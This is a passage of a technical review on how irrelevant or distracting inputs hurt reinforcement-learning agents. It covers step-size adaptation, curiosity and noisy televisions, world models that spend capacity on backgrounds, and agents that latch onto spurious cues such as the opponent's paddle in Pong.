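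Sutton's test problem has 20 random inputs. Fifteen are irrelevant, and the other five have weights of +1 or −1. Every 20 samples, one of those five weights changes sign, so the learner has to keep learning. IDBD did as well as a learner that was given in advance the list of irrelevant inputs.

Adam and RMSProp, the usual methods for adapting step sizes in neural networks, did slightly worse than a single fixed step size. They scale each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, the signal used to update that weight. All 20 inputs have the same variance and share the same prediction error, so these methods give them all the same step size.

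According to *Evidence That Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta Is an Attribute-Efficient Linear Learner*, the number of errors made by the Perceptron, a classic linear learner, grows almost in proportion to the total number of inputs. For another algorithm, Winnow, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. In experiments with many irrelevant inputs, Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD) performed about as well as Winnow.

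IDBD has not become a standard part of deep learning, partly because $\theta$ is hard to set. When Degris and colleagues varied the size of the target weights between 0.1 and 10, the best value of $\theta$ changed by five orders of magnitude. They consider a practical version for deep networks an open problem.

### How low the cost can go in theory

Efroni, Foster and colleagues asked whether the amount of data a reinforcement learning agent needs could also grow only logarithmically with the number of variables. In their model, the state consists of $d$ variables with $S$ possible values each. The agent's actions influence at most $k$ of them, and the rest affect neither those variables nor the reward. A standard table-based method needs an amount of data that grows with $S^d$, while their algorithm, ExoRL, needs an amount polynomial in $S^k$ and $\log d$.

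For example, two relevant variables with ten values each make 100 relevant states. Adding ten irrelevant variables of the same kind raises the total number of states to $10^{12}$, and adding another ten raises it to $10^{22}$. The second addition raises the natural logarithm of the number of variables only from about 2.5 to 3.1.

ExoRL avoids entanglement by exploring only with policies that ignore exogenous variables. It builds these policies one time step at a time, using a statistical test to add variables that the agent can influence. It needs to find only enough of these variables to reach every relevant state about as reliably as any policy could. The guarantee requires an upper limit on $k$ and a minimum probability of reaching each reachable relevant state.

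The algorithm also receives the variables separately, unlike an agent that learns from images. According to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), earlier algorithms for the exogenous block model needed either this kind of separation or deterministic dynamics. The paper's own algorithm needs neither, but it requires the agent to be able to return to states it has already visited, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible for a robot.

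These savings depend on the exogenous variables being irrelevant to reward. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) measured regret, the reward an agent loses while learning. In their setting, the main part of the regret depends only on the size of the exogenous part of the state, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. A driving agent, for example, can't avoid losing some reward while it learns how traffic behaves.

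### Deep agents with added inputs

Neural networks could in principle learn to ignore useless inputs, and they often do when there are few of them. In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) added random numbers as extra inputs for simulated robots and trained two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, for a million steps. On three of the four robots, neither algorithm learned a decent policy when 98 percent of the inputs were noise. For the cheetah, that meant 833 noise inputs and 17 real ones. On the humanoid, which has 376 real inputs, both algorithms failed even at 90 percent noise.

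The remedy removes 80 percent of the connections in the network's first layer. Every 1,000 steps, it deletes the weakest 5 percent of those that remain and adds the same number in random places. Connections to useful inputs tend to grow stronger and survive. Agents with this change scored about as well as standard agents without noise, even with 98 percent noise on the three smaller robots and 90 percent on the humanoid.

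More recent results suggest that fewer useless inputs can harm learning as much if they look like real measurements. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) trained SAC for 300,000 steps on tasks with a maximum score of 1,000.

| Task | Real inputs | Score with no added inputs | 6 added | 50 added | 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 24 | 785 | 857 | 902 | 414 |
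| Cheetah | 17 | 472 | 508 | 113 | 63 |
| Reacher | 6 | 925 | 748 | 12 | 8 |

*Averages over five runs, from Liu and colleagues.*

The walker's higher scores with 6 and 50 added inputs are probably due to chance, because its results varied widely between runs. The damage depended more on the ratio of added to real inputs than on the number added. Fifty added inputs made no measurable difference to the walker but ruined the reacher's performance. In a further test with three runs per setting, the score relative to an agent without added inputs was roughly proportional to this ratio raised to the power −1.71, so doubling the ratio cuts the relative score by about 70 percent.

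The six added inputs in the easiest setting vary on their own. The larger sets also include inputs that mimic the scale and rhythm of real ones, and others that drift over the episode, so they can correlate with reward. This may be why 100 inputs hurt the cheetah's performance so badly here, whereas Grooten and colleagues found that SAC fell far behind their method only at around 320 noise inputs. But the difference could also come from the shorter training here or from the different versions of the task used in the two studies. Training the same agent with random inputs in one run and an equal number of imitation inputs in another would separate these explanations.

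### Curiosity and the noisy television

Useless inputs can also change where an agent goes. When rewards are rare, researchers often add a curiosity bonus to encourage exploration. The agent then learns from $r^{e} + \beta r^{i}$, where $r^{e}$ is the environment's reward, $r^{i}$ is the bonus and $\beta$ now sets the bonus's weight. A common bonus is the agent's error in predicting its next observation. New places are hard to predict, so the bonus there starts large and shrinks as the agent's predictions improve.

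An agent can never learn to predict random noise. The best it can do is predict the average, which leaves an error equal to the variance of the noise. Suppose an agent is rewarded for prediction error. In a new corridor the error starts at 5 and falls to 0.1 after a few visits, while a television showing static always gives an error of 1. The agent explores the corridor first, then goes back to the television and has no reason to leave.

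In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. With the television there, the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly. The action matters because it lets the agent produce surprises at any time. Noise that looks the same from everywhere, such as flicker over the whole screen, doesn't draw the agent to any particular place, but it can hide the smaller differences in the surprise bonus between familiar and new places.

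Several later methods try to reward only uncertainty that more data can reduce. One trains several predictors and uses their disagreement as the bonus. When shown static, they all eventually predict the same average, so the bonus disappears. Another estimates how noisy each situation is and subtracts that from the prediction error. Hou, An and Du (2025) argue in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that most existing methods need either strong assumptions about the state space or a great deal of data to filter out noise.

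Hou and colleagues instead reward learning progress, meaning how much the agent's predictions have improved. Their bonus is

$$r^{i} = g(o, a) - \log(\text{current squared error})$$

where $g$ is a second network that estimates the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the model would have made after action $a$ and observation $o$. If an update halves the error, the bonus is about 0.69. On static, the new model does no better than the old one, so the bonus averages zero. In tests with added noise, agents using this bonus explored more of a 3D maze than agents using earlier methods, and earned more reward in Atari games.

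Without the second network, the agent could compare its error on a single observation before and after an update. But it would then be rewarded for fitting a frame of static, which makes the model slightly better at predicting that one frame even though the next will be different. *Curiosity-Critic*, a 2026 study of a simulated world with both predictable and random cells, reports that an agent with this simpler bonus finished with an average prediction error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. An agent with a learned critic network got below an error of 3.0 more than 21,000 steps before the agent with the simpler bonus.

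Rewarding an agent for learning progress solves the problem of noise, but irrelevant objects can still distract it. The ducks on the pond and the beams in Beam Rider move in patterns that a model can learn, so the agent earns a bonus for watching them until its model has learned them. Learning complicated patterns can take a long time and use much of the model's capacity.

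## World models that spend their capacity on the background

A world model can use up its capacity on irrelevant details, such as ducks and light beams, even when the agent gets no curiosity bonus for watching them. The Dreamer world models learn largely by reconstructing the images they receive, and most of an image is usually background.

### How Dreamer trains its world model

DreamerV3, the version that most current studies use, summarizes the agent's experience in a latent state with two parts. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, write them as

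$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

The memory $h_t$ carries information forward from the previous step, including the last action. The second part, $z_t$, adds what the new image $o_t$ shows. Another network estimates $z_t$ from the memory alone, which lets the model continue a sequence without more images. The policy trains on these simulated sequences, so it gets much more practice than the agent does in the real environment.

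The world model learns by reducing the sum of four losses:

- the image loss, which is the error in reconstructing $o_t$ from the latent state
- the error in predicting the reward
- the error in predicting whether the episode continues
- a penalty for any difference between $z_t$ and the estimate made without the image.

The image loss adds up the errors at every pixel. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number. Suppose the agent has to catch a ball that covers 12 of the 4,096 pixels, and each pixel the model gets completely wrong adds 1 to the loss. Leaving out the ball adds 12 to the loss, but reducing the error on the other 4,084 pixels, which show the background, by one percentage point lowers the loss by about 41.

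The penalty offers some protection against random noise. The memory can't predict a background that changes at random, so recording that background in $z_t$ increases the penalty. Recording a background that moves predictably adds much less to the penalty and still reduces the image loss across thousands of pixels.

Zhang and colleagues examined what DreamerV3 retains when a colored shape covers roughly 2 to 20 percent of the image and a randomly chosen video frame fills the rest. The agent's actions change the object's color, size and shape, while its position jumps at random. Small networks trained to recover these properties from the latent state identified color and size almost perfectly, but shape only 69 percent of the time. After the model had continued the sequence for 15 steps without images, accuracy for shape fell to 29 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

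Yet DreamerV3 recorded the object's position very accurately, although the position was random and useless for prediction. This makes sense because the model has to reconstruct pixels, and drawing the object in the wrong place gets all its pixels wrong, while drawing a pentagon instead of a circle affects only those near the edge. The test had no meaningful reward, so it shows what the model represents but not how well an agent would play.

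### When the most accurate model is the wrong one

Freed and colleagues call this a case of *objective mismatch*, a term they credit to a 2020 paper by Lambert and colleagues. The model that predicts images best may not support the best policy. In the ball example, a model that leaves out the ball but draws the background perfectly has a lower image loss than one that draws the ball perfectly but gets 1 percent of the background wrong. But a policy trained in the model without a ball can't learn to catch. The reward loss encourages the model to include the ball, which it needs to predict when a catch will score, but this signal is weak if the agent rarely catches anything.

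Dropping the image loss and relying on reward alone is risky. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) notes that reward prediction gives a much weaker training signal and often fails to produce a rich enough representation. Reconstruction provides thousands of error signals per image from the first step of training, even if most of them concern the background.

A larger model may have enough capacity to model both the background and the task. Freed and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to turn a faucet in front of photographed indoor scenes. A DreamerV3 model with 0.7 million parameters scored 105, while one with 10.5 million scored 851. Their method, VIBES, replaces reconstruction with a loss based on bisimulation. It scored 757 with 3.3 million parameters, which was not significantly different from the larger DreamerV3's score.

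The researchers also compared how the two models organized images. For each image, they found the five images from other episodes with the most similar latent states. With the larger DreamerV3, 41 percent of these showed the same indoor scene as the original image, compared with 6 percent for VIBES. If the scene had no influence, the figure would be about 1 percent. So the larger DreamerV3 still devoted part of its latent state to the scenery, but it had enough capacity left for the agent to turn the faucet. The scenes stayed fixed within each episode, which makes them easier to model than video.

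### The Distracting Control Suite

Most tests of this problem use *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), which builds on an existing set of simulated control tasks. The original tasks have a plain, fixed background, so almost everything that changes in the image matters to the task. The suite keeps the physics the same but adds up to 60 background videos, random changes to the colors of all objects, and changes in the camera's angle and distance. LAPO and LAOM were later tested with these distractors.

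A researcher can keep each distraction fixed during an episode or let it change smoothly from frame to frame. The strength of the color and camera changes runs from 0 to 1. The "easy" benchmark uses four videos and a strength of 0.1, which lets the camera swing up to 9 degrees in each direction. The "medium" benchmark uses eight videos and a strength of 0.2.

Stone and colleagues tested two algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt, with and without random cropping, which shifts the training images slightly. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps on six tasks, and most experiments used five random seeds.

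| Distractions | SAC with cropping | QT-Opt with cropping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 836 | 820 |
| Easy, fixed during an episode | 182 | 317 |
| Easy, changing | 270 | 343 |
| Medium, fixed during an episode | 113 | 165 |
| Medium, changing | 89 | 103 |

*Average scores over six tasks, from Stone and colleagues. The agents trained with the distractions present.*

With changing distractions at the medium level, the agents barely outperformed one whose camera pointed away from the scene. The distractions did more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. With easy, changing distractions, QT-Opt kept 80 percent of its score when only the camera changed, 97 percent when only the colors changed, and 87 percent with only video backgrounds. Multiplying these gives 68 percent, but QT-Opt kept only 42 percent with all three.

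Agents trained on clean images handled new colors fairly well, losing half their score only at a strength of about 0.6, compared with 0.2 for camera changes. Background changes lowered scores the most, and the best agents lost half their score when a video was blended in at less than 10 percent of full strength. Training with background changes helped considerably, training with camera changes helped somewhat, and training with color changes made little difference.

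As the number of training videos increased, agents did worse on those videos and better on unseen ones, though the improvement on unseen videos leveled off. Moving backgrounds also led to better scores than still ones, possibly because each episode then contained many different images instead of one.

None of these agents had a world model, so reconstruction can't explain why their performance dropped. SAC and QT-Opt are *model-free*, meaning they learn values or a policy directly from experience.

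### Scores in 2026

Scores on these tasks have improved since 2021, but standard DreamerV3 still does badly. Freed and colleagues measured an average score of 277 for DreamerV3 on the same six tasks with all three kinds of distraction, below the 343 that QT-Opt achieved in 2021. VIBES averaged 701. Two other studies from 2026 used only background distractions and different sets of tasks.

| Study and type of background | DreamerV3, clean | DreamerV3, distracted | Best alternative, distracted |
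|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and Huber, random frames | 777 | 397 | TaskSense, 490 |
| Zhang and colleagues, video in order | 826 | 165 | R2-Dreamer, 574 |
| Zhang and colleagues, random frames | 826 | 247 | StarWM-R, 542 |

*Averages over six tasks. Those for Zhang and colleagues are calculated from their scores for each task.*

DreamerV3 scored lower on four of the six tasks that Zhang and colleagues used when the background videos played in order than when the frames were random, even though it trained three times as long with the ordered videos. One would expect this if predictable backgrounds take up more of the model's capacity.

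Removing the image decoder, which does the reconstruction, only partly solves the problem. R2-Dreamer has no decoder and came first with ordered videos, but its average fell to 140 with random frames. Its training uses consistency over time, which random frames remove. StarWM-R keeps the decoder but reconstructs mainly the regions that an attention module selects, and it averaged about 540 with both kinds of background. TaskSense also reconstructs only selected regions, which somewhat lowered its performance on clean images, where it averaged 708. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) reports that its decoder-free model outperformed Dreamer in small-scale experiments, both with added distractors and with natural video.

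The size of the important object seems to matter too. Freed and colleagues trained a version of VIBES with the same network design but with image reconstruction as its objective.

| Task | With reconstruction | With the VIBES objective |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 639 | 574 |
| Cheetah run | 469 | 489 |
| Reacher | 360 | 930 |
| Ball in cup | 144 | 844 |

*Average scores over five seeds, from Freed and colleagues. Two other tasks are not shown.*

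Reconstruction worked about as well on tasks where the agent's body is the only thing to track, but far worse when success depended on a small target or ball. A plausible reason is that these objects cover few pixels, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Freed and colleagues do not establish when reconstruction remains competitive.

### Representations that lose the fruit

Objectives that don't reconstruct pixels can also miss information the agent needs. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied three objectives based on mutual information. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $Z_t$ be the representation at time $t$ and $A_t$ the action.

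| Objective | What it measures | Sufficient for any reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$ | How well the current representation and action predict the next representation | Yes |
| State-only: $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$ | How well the current representation predicts a later one without the action | No |
| Inverse: $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$ | How well two representations reveal the action | No |

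A representation is sufficient in this sense if it merges two states only when every action has the same value in both, assuming the agent acts optimally afterward. An agent can then learn the best policy from the representation alone. Rakelly and colleagues proved the results in the last column, using small counterexamples for the two failures. In these counterexamples, a representation that maximized the objective merged states that require different actions, and the resulting policy earned half the best possible reward. Adding the immediate reward to the inverse objective did not solve the problem.

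They then tested the objectives on Catcher, a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each representation on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it and used it as the input to a SAC agent. The representation trained with the inverse objective captured the fruit's position poorly, because the agent doesn't control the fruit and its position isn't needed to infer the paddle's movements. In a second version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that must be open to catch anything. A single action sets the gripper's state, so the current image doesn't help predict the gripper's next state. Predictions of the gripper's state from the representation trained with the state-only objective were about as accurate as guessing.

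Rakelly and colleagues next replaced the plain background with ten colored circles, redrawn at every step. The gap between the forward objective and the others widened. The researchers suggest that when an objective does not require the network to represent the fruit or the gripper, the network may represent the circles instead. Their main measurements support only part of this explanation, because they show that the representation lost the fruit or the gripper but not that it included the circles instead.

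The forward objective lets the model ignore these circles because they are unpredictable, but requires it to retain everything predictable, even details that are irrelevant to the task.

### A background that depends on the agent's actions

Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, designed a test in which the background is complex, useless and completely predictable. They called it Reafferent Control, after the biological term for sensations caused by an animal's own movements. For example, a dancer's shadow follows every movement but doesn't help the dancer choose the next one.

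The background is a grid of 16 by 16 randomly colored squares. There are 2,500 such grids, one for each combination of 625 time values and four ranges of the first component of the agent's last action. A model given the last action and the elapsed time can therefore predict the entire background if it has memorized the grids. Memorizing them uses a lot of capacity and provides no information about how the simulated body moves.

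Many methods for filtering out distractors assume that irrelevant things are unrelated to the agent's actions, to its reward or to both. Here the background responds to actions, like the engine flame in the invented shooting game, so a method that keeps whatever the agent controls may keep the background too. The background may also correlate with reward, because it reveals the action and the time. For example, a cheetah that speeds up during an episode earns more reward later, so knowing the time helps predict the reward.

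Hutson and colleagues compared their method, Policy-Shaped Prediction (PSP), with four other world models and the model-free agent DrQv2. Among the world models, Task Informed Abstraction (TIA) separates features related to reward from the rest, Denoised MDP also considers what the agent controls, and DreamerPro does not reconstruct images.

| Agent | Cheetah, clean | Cheetah, unrelated video | Cheetah, Reafferent | Hopper, Reafferent |
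|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 | 5 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 | 4 |
| TIA | 774 | 549 | 200 | 1 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 | 2 |
| PSP | 712 | 409 | 383 | 129 |
| DrQv2 (model-free) | 736 | 364 | 565 | 210 |

*Average scores over three runs on Cheetah Run and Hopper Stand, from Hutson and colleagues, rounded.*

The four earlier world models all did badly on the Reafferent tasks. Denoised MDP kept about half its Cheetah score when the background was an unrelated video, but only 1 percent when the background depended on the agent's actions. DreamerPro, which does not reconstruct images, also failed, which shows again that removing reconstruction is not enough. DreamerV3 reproduced the colored squares accurately, but the cheetah in its images was blurred or missing, especially when the result of a movement was uncertain. DreamerV3 had less trouble with backgrounds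 it could not learn to predict.

More recent methods may have the same weakness. StarWM and TaskSense both train their attention partly by predicting the agent's actions, and in the Reafferent test the background alone reveals part of the last action. The published tests of both methods use backgrounds unrelated to the agent's actions. *CF-JEPA* (2026), a world model that plans without reward data, explicitly assumes that all visual distractors belong to the uncontrollable part of the state.

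### Weighting pixels by their effect on the policy

PSP keeps DreamerV3's image loss but gives more weight to the parts of the image that affect the agent's choice of action. At each training step it proceeds as follows:

1. It adds up the components of the policy's average action to get a single number, $a$.
2. It calculates how much a small change to each pixel $x_j$ would change $a$. This is the gradient $\partial a / \partial x_j$.
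3. It averages the size of these gradients over each object, using masks from the original SAM segmentation model.
4. It uses the averages to weight the image loss.

The weight for pixel $i$, which belongs to segment $S$, begins as

$$W_i = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \left| \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j} \right|$$

PSP rescales these weights so that they average 1 over the image, giving $W_i'$, and then mixes in a small equal weight for every pixel:

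$$L_{\text{image}} = \sum_i \left(0.9\, W_i' + 0.1\right)(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2$$

Suppose the cheetah covers 400 of the 4,096 pixels, and the policy is ten times as sensitive to a cheetah pixel as to a background pixel. Each cheetah pixel then gets a weight of about 4.9 and each background pixel about 0.6. The cheetah's share of the total weight rises from 10 percent to 48 percent.

PSP averages gradients over objects because gradients for individual pixels are noisy. The equal weight helps early in training, when the policy is almost random and its gradients are a poor guide to what matters. If the loss were weighted only by these gradients, the model might never represent the things that a better policy would need.

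Hutson and colleagues based the weights on the policy because they expected the policy to depend on finer details than the value estimate does. Knowing whether the cheetah has flipped over may be enough to judge how well a run is going, but the agent also needs to know how far each leg is from the ground to choose its next action.

PSP also trains a small network to predict the last action from the encoded image, and trains the image encoder to make that prediction fail. Dreamer's memory already receives the action directly, so the encoder can leave it out without losing information, and the colored background becomes less useful to encode. All these additions affect only training, and the finished agent runs as an ordinary DreamerV3 agent.

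The researchers removed parts of PSP to see what each contributed to the Cheetah scores.

| Version | Clean | Reafferent |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 158 |
| Action-hiding only | 674 | 324 |
| Policy weights only | 418 | 379 |
| Value weights only | 382 | 446 |
| Policy weights and object averaging | 654 | 231 |
| Policy weights and action-hiding | 742 | 188 |
| Full PSP | 712 | 383 |

*Averages over three runs, from Hutson and colleagues. "Action-hiding" is the part that removes the last action from the encoded image.*

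The full method scores well in both settings, but the gains from its parts don't simply add. Policy weights alone matched full PSP on the Reafferent task and did worse only on clean images. Hiding the action by itself doubled DreamerV3's score. That part suits the Reafferent task unusually well because the background encodes the last action. It may help less against distractors that are predictable for other reasons, such as ducks on a steady course.

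The evidence on Hopper is even weaker. PSP's average score of 129 comes from one successful run, which scored 378, and two failures. None of the 12 runs with the other world models succeeded, so PSP probably has some advantage, but it is far from reliable.

PSP also depends on its segmentation model. With an unrelated grayscale video behind the hopper, the score fell from 418 to 187 when the researchers switched from SAM to the smallest version of SAM 2. A larger version of SAM 2 raised it to 465. The researchers suspected that the small model had trouble separating the gray platform from the gray video. On Cheetah, the small model worked about as well as SAM.

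*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a similar weighting but measures sensitivity by covering part of the image and checking how much the controller's action changes. It also penalizes the world model when the controller would act differently on a reconstructed image than on the original.

### Encoders trained by the policy's own objective

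DrQv2 had the highest average score on both Reafferent tasks, despite having no special protection against distractors. On Cheetah it kept 77 percent of its clean score, compared with 54 percent for PSP and 30 percent for DreamerV3. Its Hopper result is less certain because the runs varied widely, and the average of 210 probably depends on a single successful run.

Hutson and colleagues attribute DrQv2's robustness to how its image encoder learns. In Dreamer, the encoder learns from the world model's losses, and the policy has to use whatever latent state results. In DrQv2, the encoder learns as part of the same process that improves the agent's behavior, so its training doesn't favor reproducing the colored squares.

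Distractions also hurt model-free agents. Those tested on the Distracting Control Suite lost more than half their score at the easy level, and in Rakelly and colleagues' Catcher experiments, an agent that learned directly from images did poorly once the circles appeared. Without a reconstruction loss, an encoder isn't trained to reproduce the background, but it still has to learn to pick out the fruit among the circles using only the reward.

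## Irrelevant objects that predict reward during training

An encoder trained only on reward can still come to rely on an irrelevant object if that object predicts reward during training. A learning curve reveals slow learning but not this failure, because an agent that relies on such a spurious feature can learn quickly and score well in training before it fails.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

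In the Atari version of Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore learn to place its own paddle by watching its opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

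The researchers found this by building agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot starts with a list of objects and their properties, and a fixed set of functions turns the list into relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree. They call the design a concept bottleneck because everything the agent uses has to pass through quantities with ordinary names. In Pong, the tree chose actions from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

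The paper presents this problem as previously unknown, but Neuwirth and Riley had already seen signs of it in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021). They built their own version of Pong for an exhibit where visitors would play against the agent. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often won with the full 21 points. The same agents did no better than random play against a person, or against an opponent that moved at random while the ball was traveling away from it.

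Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle because the ball was hard to see. They enlarged the ball from 2 pixels to 6 and got an agent that could compete with a person.

A small calculation shows why a learner would prefer the paddle. Suppose the agent estimates the ball's height from two readings with independent errors, $b$ from the ball itself and $p$ from the opponent's paddle. The ball flickers on an Atari screen, so let its reading have an error variance of 4 and the paddle's a variance of 1. The most accurate unbiased combination weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

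$$\hat{h} = 0.2\,b + 0.8\,p$$

If the opponent stops 30 pixels away from the ball's height, the estimate is off by 24 pixels. The agent's paddle is only 16 pixels tall, so it misses the ball. More training on the normal game would not correct the weights, because no other weighting does better in that game.

The opponent's paddle is irrelevant only to predicting where the ball will arrive. It still matters for aiming, since a good player aims away from it.

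### Stopping or hiding the opponent

Researchers use two altered versions of Pong to test whether an agent depends on the opponent. In the lazy-enemy version, a program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball. In the hidden-enemy version, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible.

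In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on agents with six kinds of input. One agent learned from grayscale pixels and another from a list of object properties such as position and size. The other four learned from images in which masks had removed everything outside the objects' outlines or bounding boxes. All six trained on the normal game with the PPO algorithm.

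| Input | Normal play | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4 | not reported |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Object masks (objects keep their appearance) | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks (all objects white) | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Class masks (one shade per class) | 21 | 8 | 21 |
| A separate mask for each class | 21 | 12 | 21 |

*Average scores on a scale from −21 to 21, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of games. Each row covers three trained agents. From Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, rounded.*

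Every agent played the normal game perfectly, so their training scores did not differ. The agent given a list of objects then did worst against a lazy opponent, losing every point. Its list came from the game's memory and contained no detection errors, so clean object features did not prevent the mistake.

The altered games are no harder to learn than the originals. According to Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, earlier work found that pixel agents trained on each altered version reach the same scores as on the original. The drop therefore comes from what the agents learned in the original game.

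Three of the masked agents scored 21 with the opponent hidden but only 8 to 12 with it lazy. A stopped opponent stays on the screen as a false cue, which may mislead even an agent that can manage with the ball alone. The results also varied widely for some inputs. The 95 percent interval for binary masks ran from −2 to 20, which suggests that some of the three trained agents relied on the opponent and others did not.

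The result for pixels depends on the training algorithm and the test conditions. In the same study, pixel agents trained with two other algorithms, DQN and C51, scored 3 and 18 against the lazy opponent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of −15 and −13 for DQN and C51 agents from the same public collection. One difference is that the 2025 test repeated the agent's last action at random a quarter of the time, while the earlier test did not. Without random repeats, Pong is almost deterministic, so C51 may have scored well in the earlier test by replaying one successful rally. The scores in the table, including the 20 for object masks, also come from games without random repeats.

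### Why the object list did worst

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues explain the results by how easily a network can extract, or decode, each feature. They cite work by Hermann and colleagues, which found that networks tend to rely on the feature that is easiest to decode, even when another predicts better. They also point to locality, since a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, first combines pixels that are close together. When the ball bounces off the agent's paddle, the two are next to each other, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. In a list of properties, the heights of the ball and the opponent are equally easy to read, however far apart the objects are on the screen.

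This account fits the table, but the study did not test its parts separately. The pixel agent also used a convolutional network, so locality alone cannot be enough, and removing the background must have helped somehow. The list agent also received two frames instead of four and used a different kind of network.

SCoBots provide some further evidence. Their inputs included the distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, but they still relied on the distance to the opponent. Evidently, making the right feature easy to read is not enough when the wrong one is equally easy to read and more reliable.

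The two groups also differ over the remedy. The SCoBots researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects before training. These agents could play both the normal game and the hidden-enemy version, apparently by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also stopped agents from relying on the opponent. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues read this work as claiming that an agent needs symbolic concepts, such as a named "enemy," to correct the error. They offer their own agent as a counterexample, because it kept its score with object masks that carried no names.

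The table supports using masked images to correct the error. But the SCoBots paper argues for concepts at least as much because they help people find the error, and masked images do not show a person why an agent moved. Removing an object by name requires someone to know which object to remove. Masks do not require this knowledge, but their benefit was inconsistent. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, changes in how the cars moved lowered the scores of agents with every kind of input.

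### Scoreboards, timers and clouds

Agents can also use display elements as cues. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward is progress to the right, and tested them on 11 new levels. Maps of which pixels influenced the agents highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, as well as clouds and background textures, which slide backward as the character runs forward.

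To test whether the scoreboard alone could guide an agent, the researchers trained one that saw nothing else. It reached the same training reward of 5,000 as agents that saw the whole screen. This is possible because the game unfolds the same way each time, so the agent can use the timer to learn which button to press at each moment. Those learned timings don't help on a new level.

The researchers then trained agents on the full screen with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Average reward on the new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The improvement of roughly 10 percent shows that the scoreboard did some harm, but the gain is modest, perhaps because agents could still learn from the clouds and textures.

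Song and colleagues describe the general problem with a simple model of what the agent sees:

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the game state, and $f$ draws whatever looks and behaves the same in every level, such as monsters. $g_\theta$ draws things whose relation to the state changes with the level $\theta$, such as the scenery, and $h$ combines the two into one observation. Both parts carry information about the state, so in any one level an agent can succeed by using either.

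For example, suppose the right action is to move by $s$, and the agent receives two numbers, $x_1$ from a monster and $x_2$ from the clouds. In the training level both equal $s$. The agent's policy is

$$a = \alpha x_1 + (1 - \alpha)\, x_2$$

Every value of $\alpha$ gives the perfect action in training. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally because the inputs are identical, so $\alpha$ ends up at one half. In a new level where the clouds move the other way, $x_2 = -s$ and the agent does not move. Training on many levels with different clouds would remove this ambiguity, because only the monster would then predict the right action every time.

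Song and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-step linear control problem, in which gradient descent always leaves some weight on the level-specific inputs. In experiments on problems with more steps, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of these inputs. Adding linear layers to the policy narrowed the gap, even though they did not let the policy represent anything new.

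How much an agent memorizes also depends on the type of network. In another test, the researchers showed networks only the level-specific part, so they could score well only by memorizing each level. The simplest network could memorize 30 levels but not 50, a more complex one could memorize 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorize even 2. The networks rank in the same order on new levels of CoinRun, a platform game, where the simplest does worst and the largest does best. Networks that memorize less therefore seem to generalize better.

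CoinRun also provides a well-known example in which the cue is a place. According to the SCoBots paper, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the rewarded coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, but agents received it whether they had learned to seek the coin or the end of the level.

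### Copying a driver who brakes

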